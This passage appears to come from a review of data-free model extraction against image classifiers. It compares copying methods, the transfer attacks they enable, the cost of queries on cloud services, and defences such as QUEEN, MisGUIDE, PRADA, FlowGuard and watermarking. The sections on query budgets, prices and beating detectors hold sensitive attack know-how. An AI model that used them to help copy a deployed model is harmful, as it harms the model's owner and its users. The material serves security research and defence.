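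A student trained on synthetic images is a better base for attacks than a model trained on the real ones. Beetham and colleagues attribute this to the millions of queries behind each student, which bring its gradients closer to the teacher's. The model trained on real images learned from the true labels, not from the teacher's outputs. Two classifiers can correctly label nearly all the same photographs and still divide the space between those photographs differently. Adversarial examples exploit that space, and the student has learned from millions of the teacher's outputs on images that aren't photographs.

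The 55% is a fair baseline for an attacker who has the training data but never queries the teacher. An attacker who has the data and can also query the teacher could have it label altered photographs, as Papernot and colleagues did in 2016, and might do better than any of these students. Beetham and colleagues don't include that comparison.

A copy's accuracy is also a poor guide to its usefulness for attacks. With hard labels, the Dual Students and DFMS-HL copies differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy but by ten points in attack success. Further training with Dual Students raised the DFMS-HL copy's accuracy by more than five points but its attack success by only 0.7 points. With soft labels, the same extra training made the copy more accurate but slightly worse for attacks.

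In single-step attacks, the gradients of every soft-label student worked better than the teacher's own, which succeeded only 45.0% of the time. Beetham and colleagues suggest that the teacher's gradients are noisier, which matters more when the attacker follows them only once. With many steps, the teacher's gradients work far better than the students', so the single-step results don't show that a student's gradients are generally a better guide to the teacher's weaknesses.

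### How bad can the copy be?

Pei and colleagues report attacks with much weaker copies. IDEAL's copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier was only 33.9% accurate after 50,000 queries, yet attacks based on it fooled the teacher on 70.9% of the images that the teacher had classified correctly. A copy therefore seems to be dangerous even when it is too inaccurate to replace the teacher.

However, they let each pixel value change by up to 32 out of 255, more than ten times Beetham and colleagues' limit. With changes that large, even attacks using a DaST copy with 11.9% accuracy, barely above guessing, fooled the teacher 47.2% of the time. On CIFAR-100, attacks succeeded between 87% and 93% of the time for every method, even with copies less than 20% accurate. Much of this success probably comes from the size of the changes rather than anything the student learned about the teacher. Testing random changes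 of the same size as a control would measure how much.

Targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong class, are more informative. On CIFAR-10, attacks made with the DaST copy succeeded 10.6% of the time, about what you'd expect from picking one of the nine wrong classes at random. Attacks made with IDEAL's copy succeeded 30.8% of the time, so that copy had learned something about the teacher that an attacker could use, but its advantage is smaller than you'd think from the 70.9% figure.

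### Finding out about the training data

Rosenthal and colleagues also describe the copy as a stand-in for use in attacks meant to uncover the teacher's training data, and Zhao and colleagues list inferring sensitive data among the harms of model extraction. One such attack tests whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was in the training set. It typically relies on models being unusually confident about examples they trained on.

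A data-free student is not trained on the teacher's training records, so any information it leaks about them must come from the teacher's outputs on synthetic images. Hard labels leave out the teacher's confidence, so the risk should be lower with them than with soft labels. An attacker interested in one scan might learn more by submitting it to the teacher directly.

This is only an argument, though. The main tests of IDEAL, Dual Students and Pei and colleagues' QEDG measured accuracy, agreement with the teacher or adversarial examples, and didn't try to recover training data. Of the three harms, this one has the least evidence for copies made with a student's gradients.

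### Two tests on Microsoft Azure, both with digits

Zhang and colleagues tested IDEAL on a model hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Their student, a small LeNet, exceeded 98% accuracy after 10,000 queries. They conclude that the method is "effective and efficient for real-world APIs", although the hosted model only classified handwritten digits from MNIST.

Pei and colleagues later ran their own test on Azure, also with MNIST. They supplied the training data for the model they copied because, they explain, the service only lets users upload their own datasets. With 20,000 queries, QEDG roughly matched the accuracy that the 2022 method behind IDEAL had reached with 100,000.

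These tests do show that the methods can work over a network without knowledge of the teacher's design, which Microsoft doesn't disclose. They are weak evidence about the generator, since pure noise works almost as well on MNIST. The 98% result is also not typical of IDEAL on digits. In Pei and colleagues' laboratory tests, which used larger networks for both teacher and student, IDEAL reached only 58.8% on MNIST with 20,000 queries.

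The hosted model that Papernot and colleagues copied in 2016 also classified handwritten digits. A limited search found no later test of a student-gradient method on a company's own commercial image classifier, so the evidence from real services is still about handwritten digits. Such a test may exist, and someone who copied a model for profit would have little reason to publish it.

### What the queries would cost

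Researchers often cite the price of queries as the main obstacle to copying a model. Rosenthal and colleagues estimate that 20 million queries would cost up to $100,000, which they write "defeats the purpose of model stealing". But they based the estimate on a paper from 2016, and image queries are now much cheaper.

AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*, as of July 2026, puts the service's general image labelling at $0.0010 per image for the first million images in a month, $0.0008 for the next 4 million and $0.0006 for the 30 million after that. Sending 8 million queries in one month would therefore cost

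$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \$0.0010 + 4{,}000{,}000 \times \$0.0008 + 3{,}000{,}000 \times \$0.0006 = \$6{,}000 .$$

As of September 2025, Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists somewhat higher prices. The first 1,000 images each month are free, the rest of the first 5 million cost $1.50 per thousand, and any beyond that cost $1.00 per thousand.

| Queries in one month | At *DisGUIDE*'s half a cent each | AWS | Google Cloud |
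|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | $1,250 | $250 | $374 |
| 8 million | $40,000 | $6,000 | $10,499 |
| 20 million | $100,000 | $13,200 | $22,499 |

At AWS's prices, 20 million queries cost about 13% of the older estimate. Even 40.5 million, the disputed upper limit for IDEAL's CIFAR-10 copy, would cost about $23,600. Spreading 20 million queries over four months would raise their cost to $16,800, because the discounts start again each month.

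Price is a particularly weak obstacle to the newest methods because they use fewer queries. *DiMEx* assumes a budget below 100,000 queries to limit cost and the risk of detection, but 100,000 queries cost $100 at AWS. At that scale, rate limits and monitoring are likely to be much bigger obstacles than price.

Copying Amazon's service would presumably take many more queries than $13,200 would buy, if the method worked at all. The query counts come from copying classifiers with ten or a hundred classes and tiny images, while the prices are for services that label ordinary photographs with a much wider range of objects.

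### Models on the user's own device

Truong and colleagues consider their method a bigger threat to models that run on a user's device than to models behind a paid service. For example, an app that sorts photographs offline has to include the classifier. Its user can typically run the classifier as often as they like, without paying per image or having a server limit or record the queries. At 100 images a second, 20 million queries would take about 56 hours.

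However, someone who has the app may be able to read the model's parameters from its files, and would then not need to train a copy. Black-box copying is useful when encryption or protected hardware hides the parameters but still lets the user run the model.

Free queries also remove much of the reason to use the student's gradients. If the app returns probabilities, the copier can use DFME, whose extra queries would only take more time. The student's gradients remain useful if the app returns only the top class. Truong and colleagues warn about how easy access would be, but their published experiments copied benchmark classifiers, not apps.

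### From images to graphs

A graph neural network classifies items using their descriptions and the links between them. For example, it might sort research papers by subject using their words and citations. A generator for such a network has to invent both the descriptions and the links.

Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Secrets without Data*, trained a graph generator in three ways. It used gradients from one student plus an estimate of the teacher's gradients, from one student alone, or from two students that it was trained to make disagree. With a single student, the loss rewarded graphs on which the student's prediction differed from the teacher's hard label. The table gives the students' accuracy for one type of teacher. Cora and Pubmed are collections of linked research papers, and A-Computers is a collection of linked products.

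| Source of the generator's gradients | Cora | Pubmed | A-Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | 69.8% | 62.8% | 51.1% |
| One student and estimates of the teacher's gradients | 80.9% | 76.8% | 70.1% |
| One student | 81.1% | 76.7% | 69.6% |
| Two students | 81.3% | 76.9% | 70.2% |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 80.6% | 76.8% | 80.6% |

The version with one student did about as well as the one with estimated gradients. The version with two students did slightly better, but the difference is mostly within the variation between runs. This is good evidence that the substitution works outside images. The comparison is fairly direct because the first two versions use the same loss and differ only in where its gradients come from.

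It is less clear whether the generator learned to invent useful links. Zhuang and colleagues also tried graphs that linked each item only to itself. With one student, these gave 79.8% on Cora, 74.2% on Pubmed and 69.6% on A-Computers, so most of the benefit came from the invented descriptions.

Each query is a whole graph, with 250 items by default, so the stated budget of 100 queries gives the student 25,000 labels. That is still a small number, but it isn't comparable with 100 queries to an image classifier.

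The experiments used four public datasets and no deployed service. Zhuang and colleagues give a bank's fraud detector as an example of a model at risk. To copy one this way, an attacker would need the bank to accept an invented network of customers and return a label for each. That seems unlikely, because a fraud detector normally works on the bank's own records.

### Object detectors and energy systems

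There is less evidence for other kinds of models. Zhao and colleagues write that black-box access is enough to reconstruct the object detectors used in self-driving cars, but their claim is about model extraction in general and doesn't show that a generator trained through a student can do it. An object detector returns boxes, each with a position and a class, and may return none or dozens for one image. The confidence and class-balance losses assume one prediction per image, so they would need substantial changes.

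Energy companies use intrusion detection systems to classify network traffic as an attack or as harmless. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) worry in *FlowGuard* that an attacker could copy such a system and use the copy to design traffic that the original would let through. Such traffic could damage equipment and cause power cuts. Many of these systems return only a hard label, the setting that student-gradient methods were designed for.

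Schwarzer and colleagues tested their method for detecting the copier's queries on CIFAR-10 photographs and left data from real energy networks to future work. Network traffic could well be harder to generate than photographs, because some of its fields, such as the protocol, allow only certain values, and a gradient step may produce a message that no network would accept. The worry about energy systems is therefore plausible, but no one has shown that this method can copy the models that protect them.

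### Why distilling a language model is a different procedure

Accusations of large-scale distillation in 2026 concerned language models. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) groups data-free extraction with attacks on language and translation systems, including a 2020 attack by Wallace and colleagues on commercial translation systems. The grouping is reasonable because all of these attacks involve querying a model and training another on its answers, though they differ in where the queries come from.

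Someone distilling a language model can use prompts written by people or by another language model. The teacher answers in text, and the student learns to predict that text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This doesn't require training a generator, so the teacher's hidden gradients aren't a problem.

Each answer also contains far more information than an image label. A hard label from a ten-class classifier identifies one of ten classes, while a 500-token answer gives the student 500 predictions to learn from.

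The method wouldn't transfer easily to text. A generator can follow the student's gradient by making a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't change the word "cat" slightly. Researchers can calculate gradients for the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the student, but changing one token's list slightly usually doesn't produce another token's list. The teacher accepts only tokens, so the copier would need a way to turn the result back into them.

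The closest language example to this attack in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* is work by Krishna and colleagues, who copied text classifiers in 2020 by querying them with random or unrelated text. Their method resembles querying an image classifier with noise or with photographs from another collection, and it doesn't require a trained generator.

The 2026 accusations are therefore evidence that companies take copying through queries seriously, but not that anyone has used a student's gradients to do it. The service's records could help show whether someone did so in a particular case, because prompts from a generator trained that way would probably look like nonsense, while ordinary distillation prompts would read like customer requests.

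## What can the owner of a model do about it?

The simplest defence is to return only the top class. This takes no extra computing and defeats gradient estimation, because a tiny change to an image almost never changes its label. It doesn't stop a copier who trains the generator on a student's gradients, since the copier computes those on their own network.

Copies made from hard labels are still worse. Sanyal and colleagues ran their method with both kinds of label against the same CIFAR-10 teacher. With drawings as the proxy images, the student reached 84.5% accuracy with hard labels and 91.2% with soft ones. With photographs from 40 CIFAR-100 classes, it reached 92.1% and 94.0%, so hard labels make little difference to a copier with good pictures. The soft-label runs used 20 million queries and the hard-label runs 8 million, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. DFME lost about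 20 points even in Beetham and colleagues' best hard-label run.

If the owner returns only labels, honest customers lose the probabilities too. They can't tell from the label "cat" whether the classifier gave that class 51% or 99%, which matters if they want a person to check the doubtful cases.

### Falsifying the probabilities

An owner who wants to keep selling probabilities can falsify them. In prediction poisoning, the owner chooses false probabilities that push a student's parameters in a direction as different as possible from where the true ones would push them. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared this with several other defences, including the paper's own. The copier in that comparison queried a CIFAR-10 teacher with up to 50,000 real photographs.

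| Defence | Copy's accuracy, using the full answer | Copy's accuracy, using only the top class | Teacher's accuracy for honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 83.8% | 92.7% |
| Rounding to one decimal place | 86.8% | 83.8% | 92.7% |
| Prediction poisoning | 84.6% | 83.8% | 92.7% |
| ModelGuard | 74.9% | 83.8% | 92.7% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 83.2% | 82.1% | 90.2% |
| QUEEN | 10.0% | 81.2% | 90.0% |

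ModelGuard chooses false probabilities that raise the student's loss, and Adaptive Misinformation gives false answers to images unlike the training data.

Rounding, prediction poisoning and ModelGuard left the top class unchanged in these tests, so a student trained only on top classes did exactly as well as it did with no defence. IDEAL and DFMS-HL use only the top class, so defences that leave it unchanged can't affect them.

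QUEEN can also change the top class. It keeps a record of how much of each class a customer's queries have covered. The service maps every query to a point on a plane, where the training images of one class form a cluster with average distance $\bar{d}$ from its centre. Each new query that lands within $\bar{d}$ of the centre counts as a small disc of radius $r$, unless it overlaps an earlier one. The covered share of the cluster is

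$$\frac{r^2}{\bar{d}^{\,2}}\sum_i s_i^2 ,$$

where the weight $s_i$ falls from 0.92 at the centre to 0.5 at the edge. Once the share passes a threshold, 0.2 in the main tests, the service falsifies its answers to further queries in that area.

To push a copier's unfinished student away from the teacher's answers, the owner trains several small models as stand-ins for that student. If the teacher's answer is $p$ and the stand-ins' average answer is $q$, the customer receives $2q - p$, adjusted if necessary to make it a valid list of probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, while the stand-ins average 0.6 and 0.4. The customer then receives 0.3 and 0.7. A student that gives "cat" 0.6 should move up by 0.3 to match the teacher, but this answer pulls it down by 0.3.

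This reduced the copy's accuracy to chance when the copier trained on the full answers, but barely affected it when the copier used only the top classes. Honest users lost 2.7 points of accuracy. Chen and colleagues didn't test a trained generator. Their closest test used Jacobian-based augmentation, which alters real images using the student's gradients. In that test, too, the copy's accuracy fell to 10% with full answers but only from 63.5% to 61.5% with top classes.

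### Random answers to unusual images

A defence against hard-label copying has to give some wrong labels, preferably to the copier and not to honest customers. Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024), in *MisGUIDE*, do this by checking whether an image resembles the training data. A vision transformer, a type of image network, turns the image into a list of features $h(x)$. The service then computes

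$$D(x) = \min_c\,\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma_c^{-1}\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big),$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the mean and covariance of the features of class $c$'s training images. This is the squared distance to the nearest class, measured relative to how widely that class spreads. If it exceeds a threshold, the service gives a random answer with probability 0.7 and the true answer otherwise.

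The table gives the copies' accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the teacher's own accuracy in the last row.

| Copying method | Labels | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | MisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | soft | 88.4% | 14.0% | 22.5% |
| DisGUIDE | soft | 94.2% | 13.4% | 24.3% |
| DisGUIDE | hard | 87.5% | 22.6% | 27.3% |
| Teacher, for honest users | | 95.5% | 77.2% | 91.8% |

DisGUIDE trains its generator through two students, so this is direct evidence that a defence can work against attacks that use student gradients. Wrong labels may make the student less accurate and, through its gradients, lead the generator to produce worse queries. Gurve and colleagues don't measure these two effects separately.

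The defence lowered accuracy for honest users by 3.7 points. This implies that the service flagged about 6% of their images, given how often a flagged image gets a random answer. Those users' images came from the CIFAR-10 test set, which closely matches the training data. Customers' own photographs would differ more, so their accuracy would probably fall further.

The detector, a vision transformer, is also a better classifier than the teacher it protects, with 98.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the teacher's 95.5%. An owner with such a network would presumably sell that instead of the teacher. A fairer test would use a detector no more accurate than the teacher.

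Adaptive Misinformation protected the teacher better here, but honest users lost 18 points of accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' test, they lost under three points, and the defense hardly reduced the copy's accuracy. The owner chooses how strict the detector is, and one test used generated images as queries while the other used photographs, so neither result settles how well the method works.

### Watching a customer's queries

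A detector can also look for patterns across many queries from one customer. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, reasoned that the distances between an honest customer's images should roughly follow a normal distribution, whereas a copier's method controls how far apart its images are. Their detector works as follows:

1. The service measures how far each new image is from the nearest earlier image that the same customer sent and the teacher put in the same class. To save memory, it keeps only some of the earlier images.
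2. After 100 such distances, it begins testing them, leaving out any more than three standard deviations from the mean.
3. It computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for normally distributed numbers and lower for others, and raises an alarm if the result is below a threshold.

On handwritten digits, PRADA detected Jacobian-based augmentation after 120 queries, 20 queries after the copier ran out of real images and began sending altered ones. It needed 5,560 queries to detect a slower method that starts with random images, and it raised no false alarms in either case. On traffic signs, it missed one method unless Juuti and colleagues made the threshold stricter. The stricter setting would raise many false alarms for a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches.

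PRADA is older than the generator methods, and later tests disagree about how well it works. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set each detector to accept 95% of honest queries and found that PRADA missed 95.5% of the CIFAR-100 photographs sent to a CIFAR-10 teacher. But Schwarzer and colleagues found that it caught more than 80% of generated queries with no false alarms. Both results could be right, since photographs from one collection may well have the ordinary spread of distances that PRADA treats as honest.

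The detector in D-ADD compares a customer's latest 16 or 32 queries with the training data. It groups them by the class the teacher gives them and, for each class, computes

$$d_c = \lVert \mu_c - m_c\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\Big[\Sigma_c + C_c - 2\big(\Sigma_c C_c\big)^{1/2}\Big].$$

Here $m_c$ and $C_c$ are the mean and covariance of the customer's features for that class, and $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the same statistics for the training images. The score is the average of $d_c$, weighted by the number of queries in each class. The weighting helps with honest customers who use only a few classes. If the score is too high, the service returns a random label.

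While also accepting 95% of honest queries, this detector missed 0.03% of the CIFAR-100 photographs. When the honest queries came from STL-10, a separate collection of similar photographs, it missed between 3.0% and 5.7%. It added less than 5 milliseconds per query. These detection tests used photographs for both the honest and the attack queries. Two sets of photographs should be harder to tell apart than photographs and a generator's output, but the tests don't directly measure how well the detectors catch a generator's output.

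### Judging each image on its own

Detectors that build up a record for each customer need to know which queries belong together. FlowGuard, Schwarzer and colleagues' method from 2026, avoids this by judging every image separately. The owner trains a continuous normalizing flow, a network that gradually transforms random noise into images like the training data. Running it backwards from an image $x$ gives the noise $z_0$ that would have produced it, and the image's log-likelihood is

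$$\ell(x) = \ell_0(z_0) - \int_0^1 \nabla\cdot f(z_t,t)\,dt .$$

The first term is the log-likelihood of the noise. The divergence $\nabla\cdot f$ measures how fast the flow $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $z_t$, the point on the path at time $t$, and the integral adds this up along the path. The service blocks any image whose likelihood is too low.

Schwarzer and colleagues compared FlowGuard with PRADA and with FDINet, which looks for distortions in the teacher's internal features. Each test used 200 generated queries and 200 ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

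| Detector | MAZE queries caught | DisGUIDE queries caught | Honest queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA, queries linked to one customer | 84.0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| PRADA, queries not linked | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FDINet, queries linked | 54.5% | 100% | 53% |
| FDINet, queries not linked | 50.0% | 100% | 53% |
| FlowGuard, either way | 96.5% | 100% | 17% |

FDINet did no better than chance at detecting MAZE, flagging honest users' images about as often as MAZE's. FlowGuard caught every query from DisGUIDE, the method here that uses student gradients.

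A real service that refused flagged queries would still turn away 17% of its honest ones, which is a serious problem when copiers are rare. If one query in 1,000 came from a copier, fewer than one in 170 flagged queries would be a copier's. A different threshold might help a lot with DisGUIDE, whose scores barely overlapped with those of honest images, but less with MAZE. The evidence comes from one dataset, one teacher and a single run of each test.

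### When the queries look natural

A detector that looks for strange images has little evidence of copying if the copier's images look like photographs. Schwarzer and colleagues leave diffusion-based generators to future work. *DiMEx*, whose copying method uses Stable Diffusion, proposes a defence called the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble, which combines two checks.

The spatial check compares the main model's label with those of several small models, each trained on part of the data. Low agreement suggests an image near a class boundary, where a copier is likely to be searching. The temporal check uses the order of the queries. For each query $t$, the service computes the step from the previous query, $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$, where $h_t$ is the main model's feature vector for query $t$. It then averages the cosine between consecutive steps over the last few queries. A high average means the steps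 keep pointing in a similar direction, which suggests a search.

On CIFAR-10, the copying method's success rate fell from 84.9% to 55.4% with the spatial check, 41.2% with the temporal check and 21.6% with both. With PRADA instead, it was 61.2%. Accuracy for honest users fell by 1.4%, and response time rose from 12.4 to 14.2 milliseconds. The paper doesn't define the success rate, so it is unclear how good a copy a rate of 21.6% represents.

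For honest customers who send unrelated images, the average cosine between consecutive steps should be close to −½, not near zero as the paper predicts. Two consecutive steps share the middle query, which is added in one and subtracted in the other. If the features have total variance $\sigma^2$, the steps' inner product averages $-\sigma^2$ and their squared lengths average $2\sigma^2$. Unrelated images are therefore easier to tell from a search than the paper implies, but a customer who sends video frames could look quite suspicious.

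The results cover only DiMEx's own copying method, which does not train a generator on a student's gradients. IDEAL makes each batch from independent noise, so its successive queries needn't drift in any direction. The spatial check might matter more against IDEAL, but nobody has measured this.

### Marking the model

An owner can also try to recognise copies of a model by watermarking it, which means training it to label a set of unusual images in a particular way. If a suspect model gives the same labels, it probably learned them from the owner's model. However, many watermarks disappear during copying because the copier never sends the owner's model anything like those images.

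In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make each marked image by shrinking pictures from four of the model's ordinary classes and tiling them into one. They give it the label that an unmarked model would be least likely to choose. An extra loss pulls the marked images towards the ordinary images with that label, so that a student learning the ordinary task tends to learn the mark too. Yang and colleagues treat a suspect model as a copy if it gives the chosen label to more than 20% of the marked images.

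On CIFAR-10, the owner's model gave the chosen label every time and an unmarked model never did. The unmarked model's rate was zero partly because the owner discards any image to which an unmarked model gives the chosen label, but it was only 0.07% before this filtering. A copy made with hard labels and real photographs scored 74.7%, and one made by Jacobian-based augmentation scored 77.1%. Honest users lost at most about one point of accuracy on the three smaller benchmarks.

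The mark is also hard to remove without ruining the copy. Storing each of a copy's parameters in four bits left the mark at 99.4%, while storing them in three bits reduced the copy's accuracy to 12%.

The evidence for generated queries is weaker. A DFME copy made with hard labels scored 97.2% on the marked images but was only 16.7% accurate on real ones. A copy that bad might give the chosen label to most images. Yang and colleagues didn't try a generator trained on student gradients. A good copy from DisGUIDE or CaBaGE would be a much better test.

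A watermark doesn't prevent copying, and the owner can check for it only by finding the copy and querying it. The watermark could help in a dispute with a competitor who sells the copy, but not against someone who keeps the copy private and uses it to prepare attacks.

### If the copier knows the defence

Defences often look best against copiers who don't know about them. Chen and colleagues also tested copiers who try to reconstruct the true probabilities from QUEEN's falsified ones. The most successful reached 84.2%, compared with 10% in the direct test and 87.4% with no defence.

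Their paper includes a theorem meant to limit how good the copy can become. It allows the service to give at most

$$\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

honest answers in the sensitive areas, where $\epsilon$ is an error and $\delta$ a probability. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 184 answers. But this standard formula gives a number of examples that is enough to measure a fixed model's error to within $\epsilon$. It doesn't show that a student trained on fewer examples must be bad.

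Gurve and colleagues report that the same reconstruction method reached only 16.2% against MisGUIDE. This makes sense, because a random answer contains no information about the true one. However, the method wasn't designed to deal with MisGUIDE's detector, so the test doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who had studied it.

Mei and colleagues analyse a copier who understands D-ADD. They find that the number of queries that get past the detector is proportional to the number of realistic images the copier has, and they assume the copier has few. The assumption suits IDEAL, which starts with no images, but not DiMEx, which can produce as many realistic images as the copier wants. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that a copier could reduce FlowGuard's advantage by training against its likelihood score, but they don't test this. *DiMEx* doesn't test its defence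 against an informed copier either.

### Is copying inevitable?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues argued in 2020 that no defence can fully protect a useful model. As Sanyal and colleagues explain, the argument treats copying as active learning, with the copier choosing examples for the teacher to label. For any tolerated error $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, some number of queries $q(\epsilon,\delta)$ is enough to produce a copy within that error with probability $1-\delta$. They conclude that "model extraction is inevitable", even with hard labels and randomised answers.

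Suppose, for example, that the teacher calls an image "light" if its average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above a hidden cutoff. Querying an image with brightness 0.5 rules out half the possible cutoffs, and each further query can halve what remains, so ten queries locate the cutoff to within 0.001. The owner could slow this down by answering some queries at random, but honest customers need answers that are right more often than not, and a copier can learn from those answers too.

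MisGUIDE fits this argument better than you might expect from the low accuracy of the copies. On a ten-class task, a flagged image still gets its true label about 37% of the time and each wrong label about 7% of the time, so the answers contain information about the teacher. DFME and DisGUIDE failed to make good use of that information within their budgets, but that doesn't prove every method would fail.

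However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that $q(\epsilon,\delta)$ is small. Ten queries are enough for a single cutoff, but a deep network has boundaries in thousands of dimensions, and the number guaranteed to suffice could be far beyond any budget. The argument is also weaker when the copier's queries look different from everyone else's, because the owner only has to give useful answers to images that an honest customer might send. This makes data-free copying easier to resist in principle than copying with real photographs.

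The usual reply is that a defence only has to make copying more expensive than training a model independently. Juuti and colleagues' results support this, since even a copier who knew PRADA's exact test and threshold needed four to eleven times as many queries to get past it. At AWS's prices, four times as many queries would raise the cost of an 8-million-query copy from $6,000 to about $20,400. A copy that normally takes 100,000 queries would cost only about $1,080 even with eleven times as many, which is probably still cheaper than collecting and labelling a good dataset.

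The reply also depends on the copier wanting a cheap replacement. An independently trained model is less useful than a copy for preparing adversarial examples, so an attacker would weigh the cost of copying against the value of a successful attack, which could be much higher than the cost of training a classifier.
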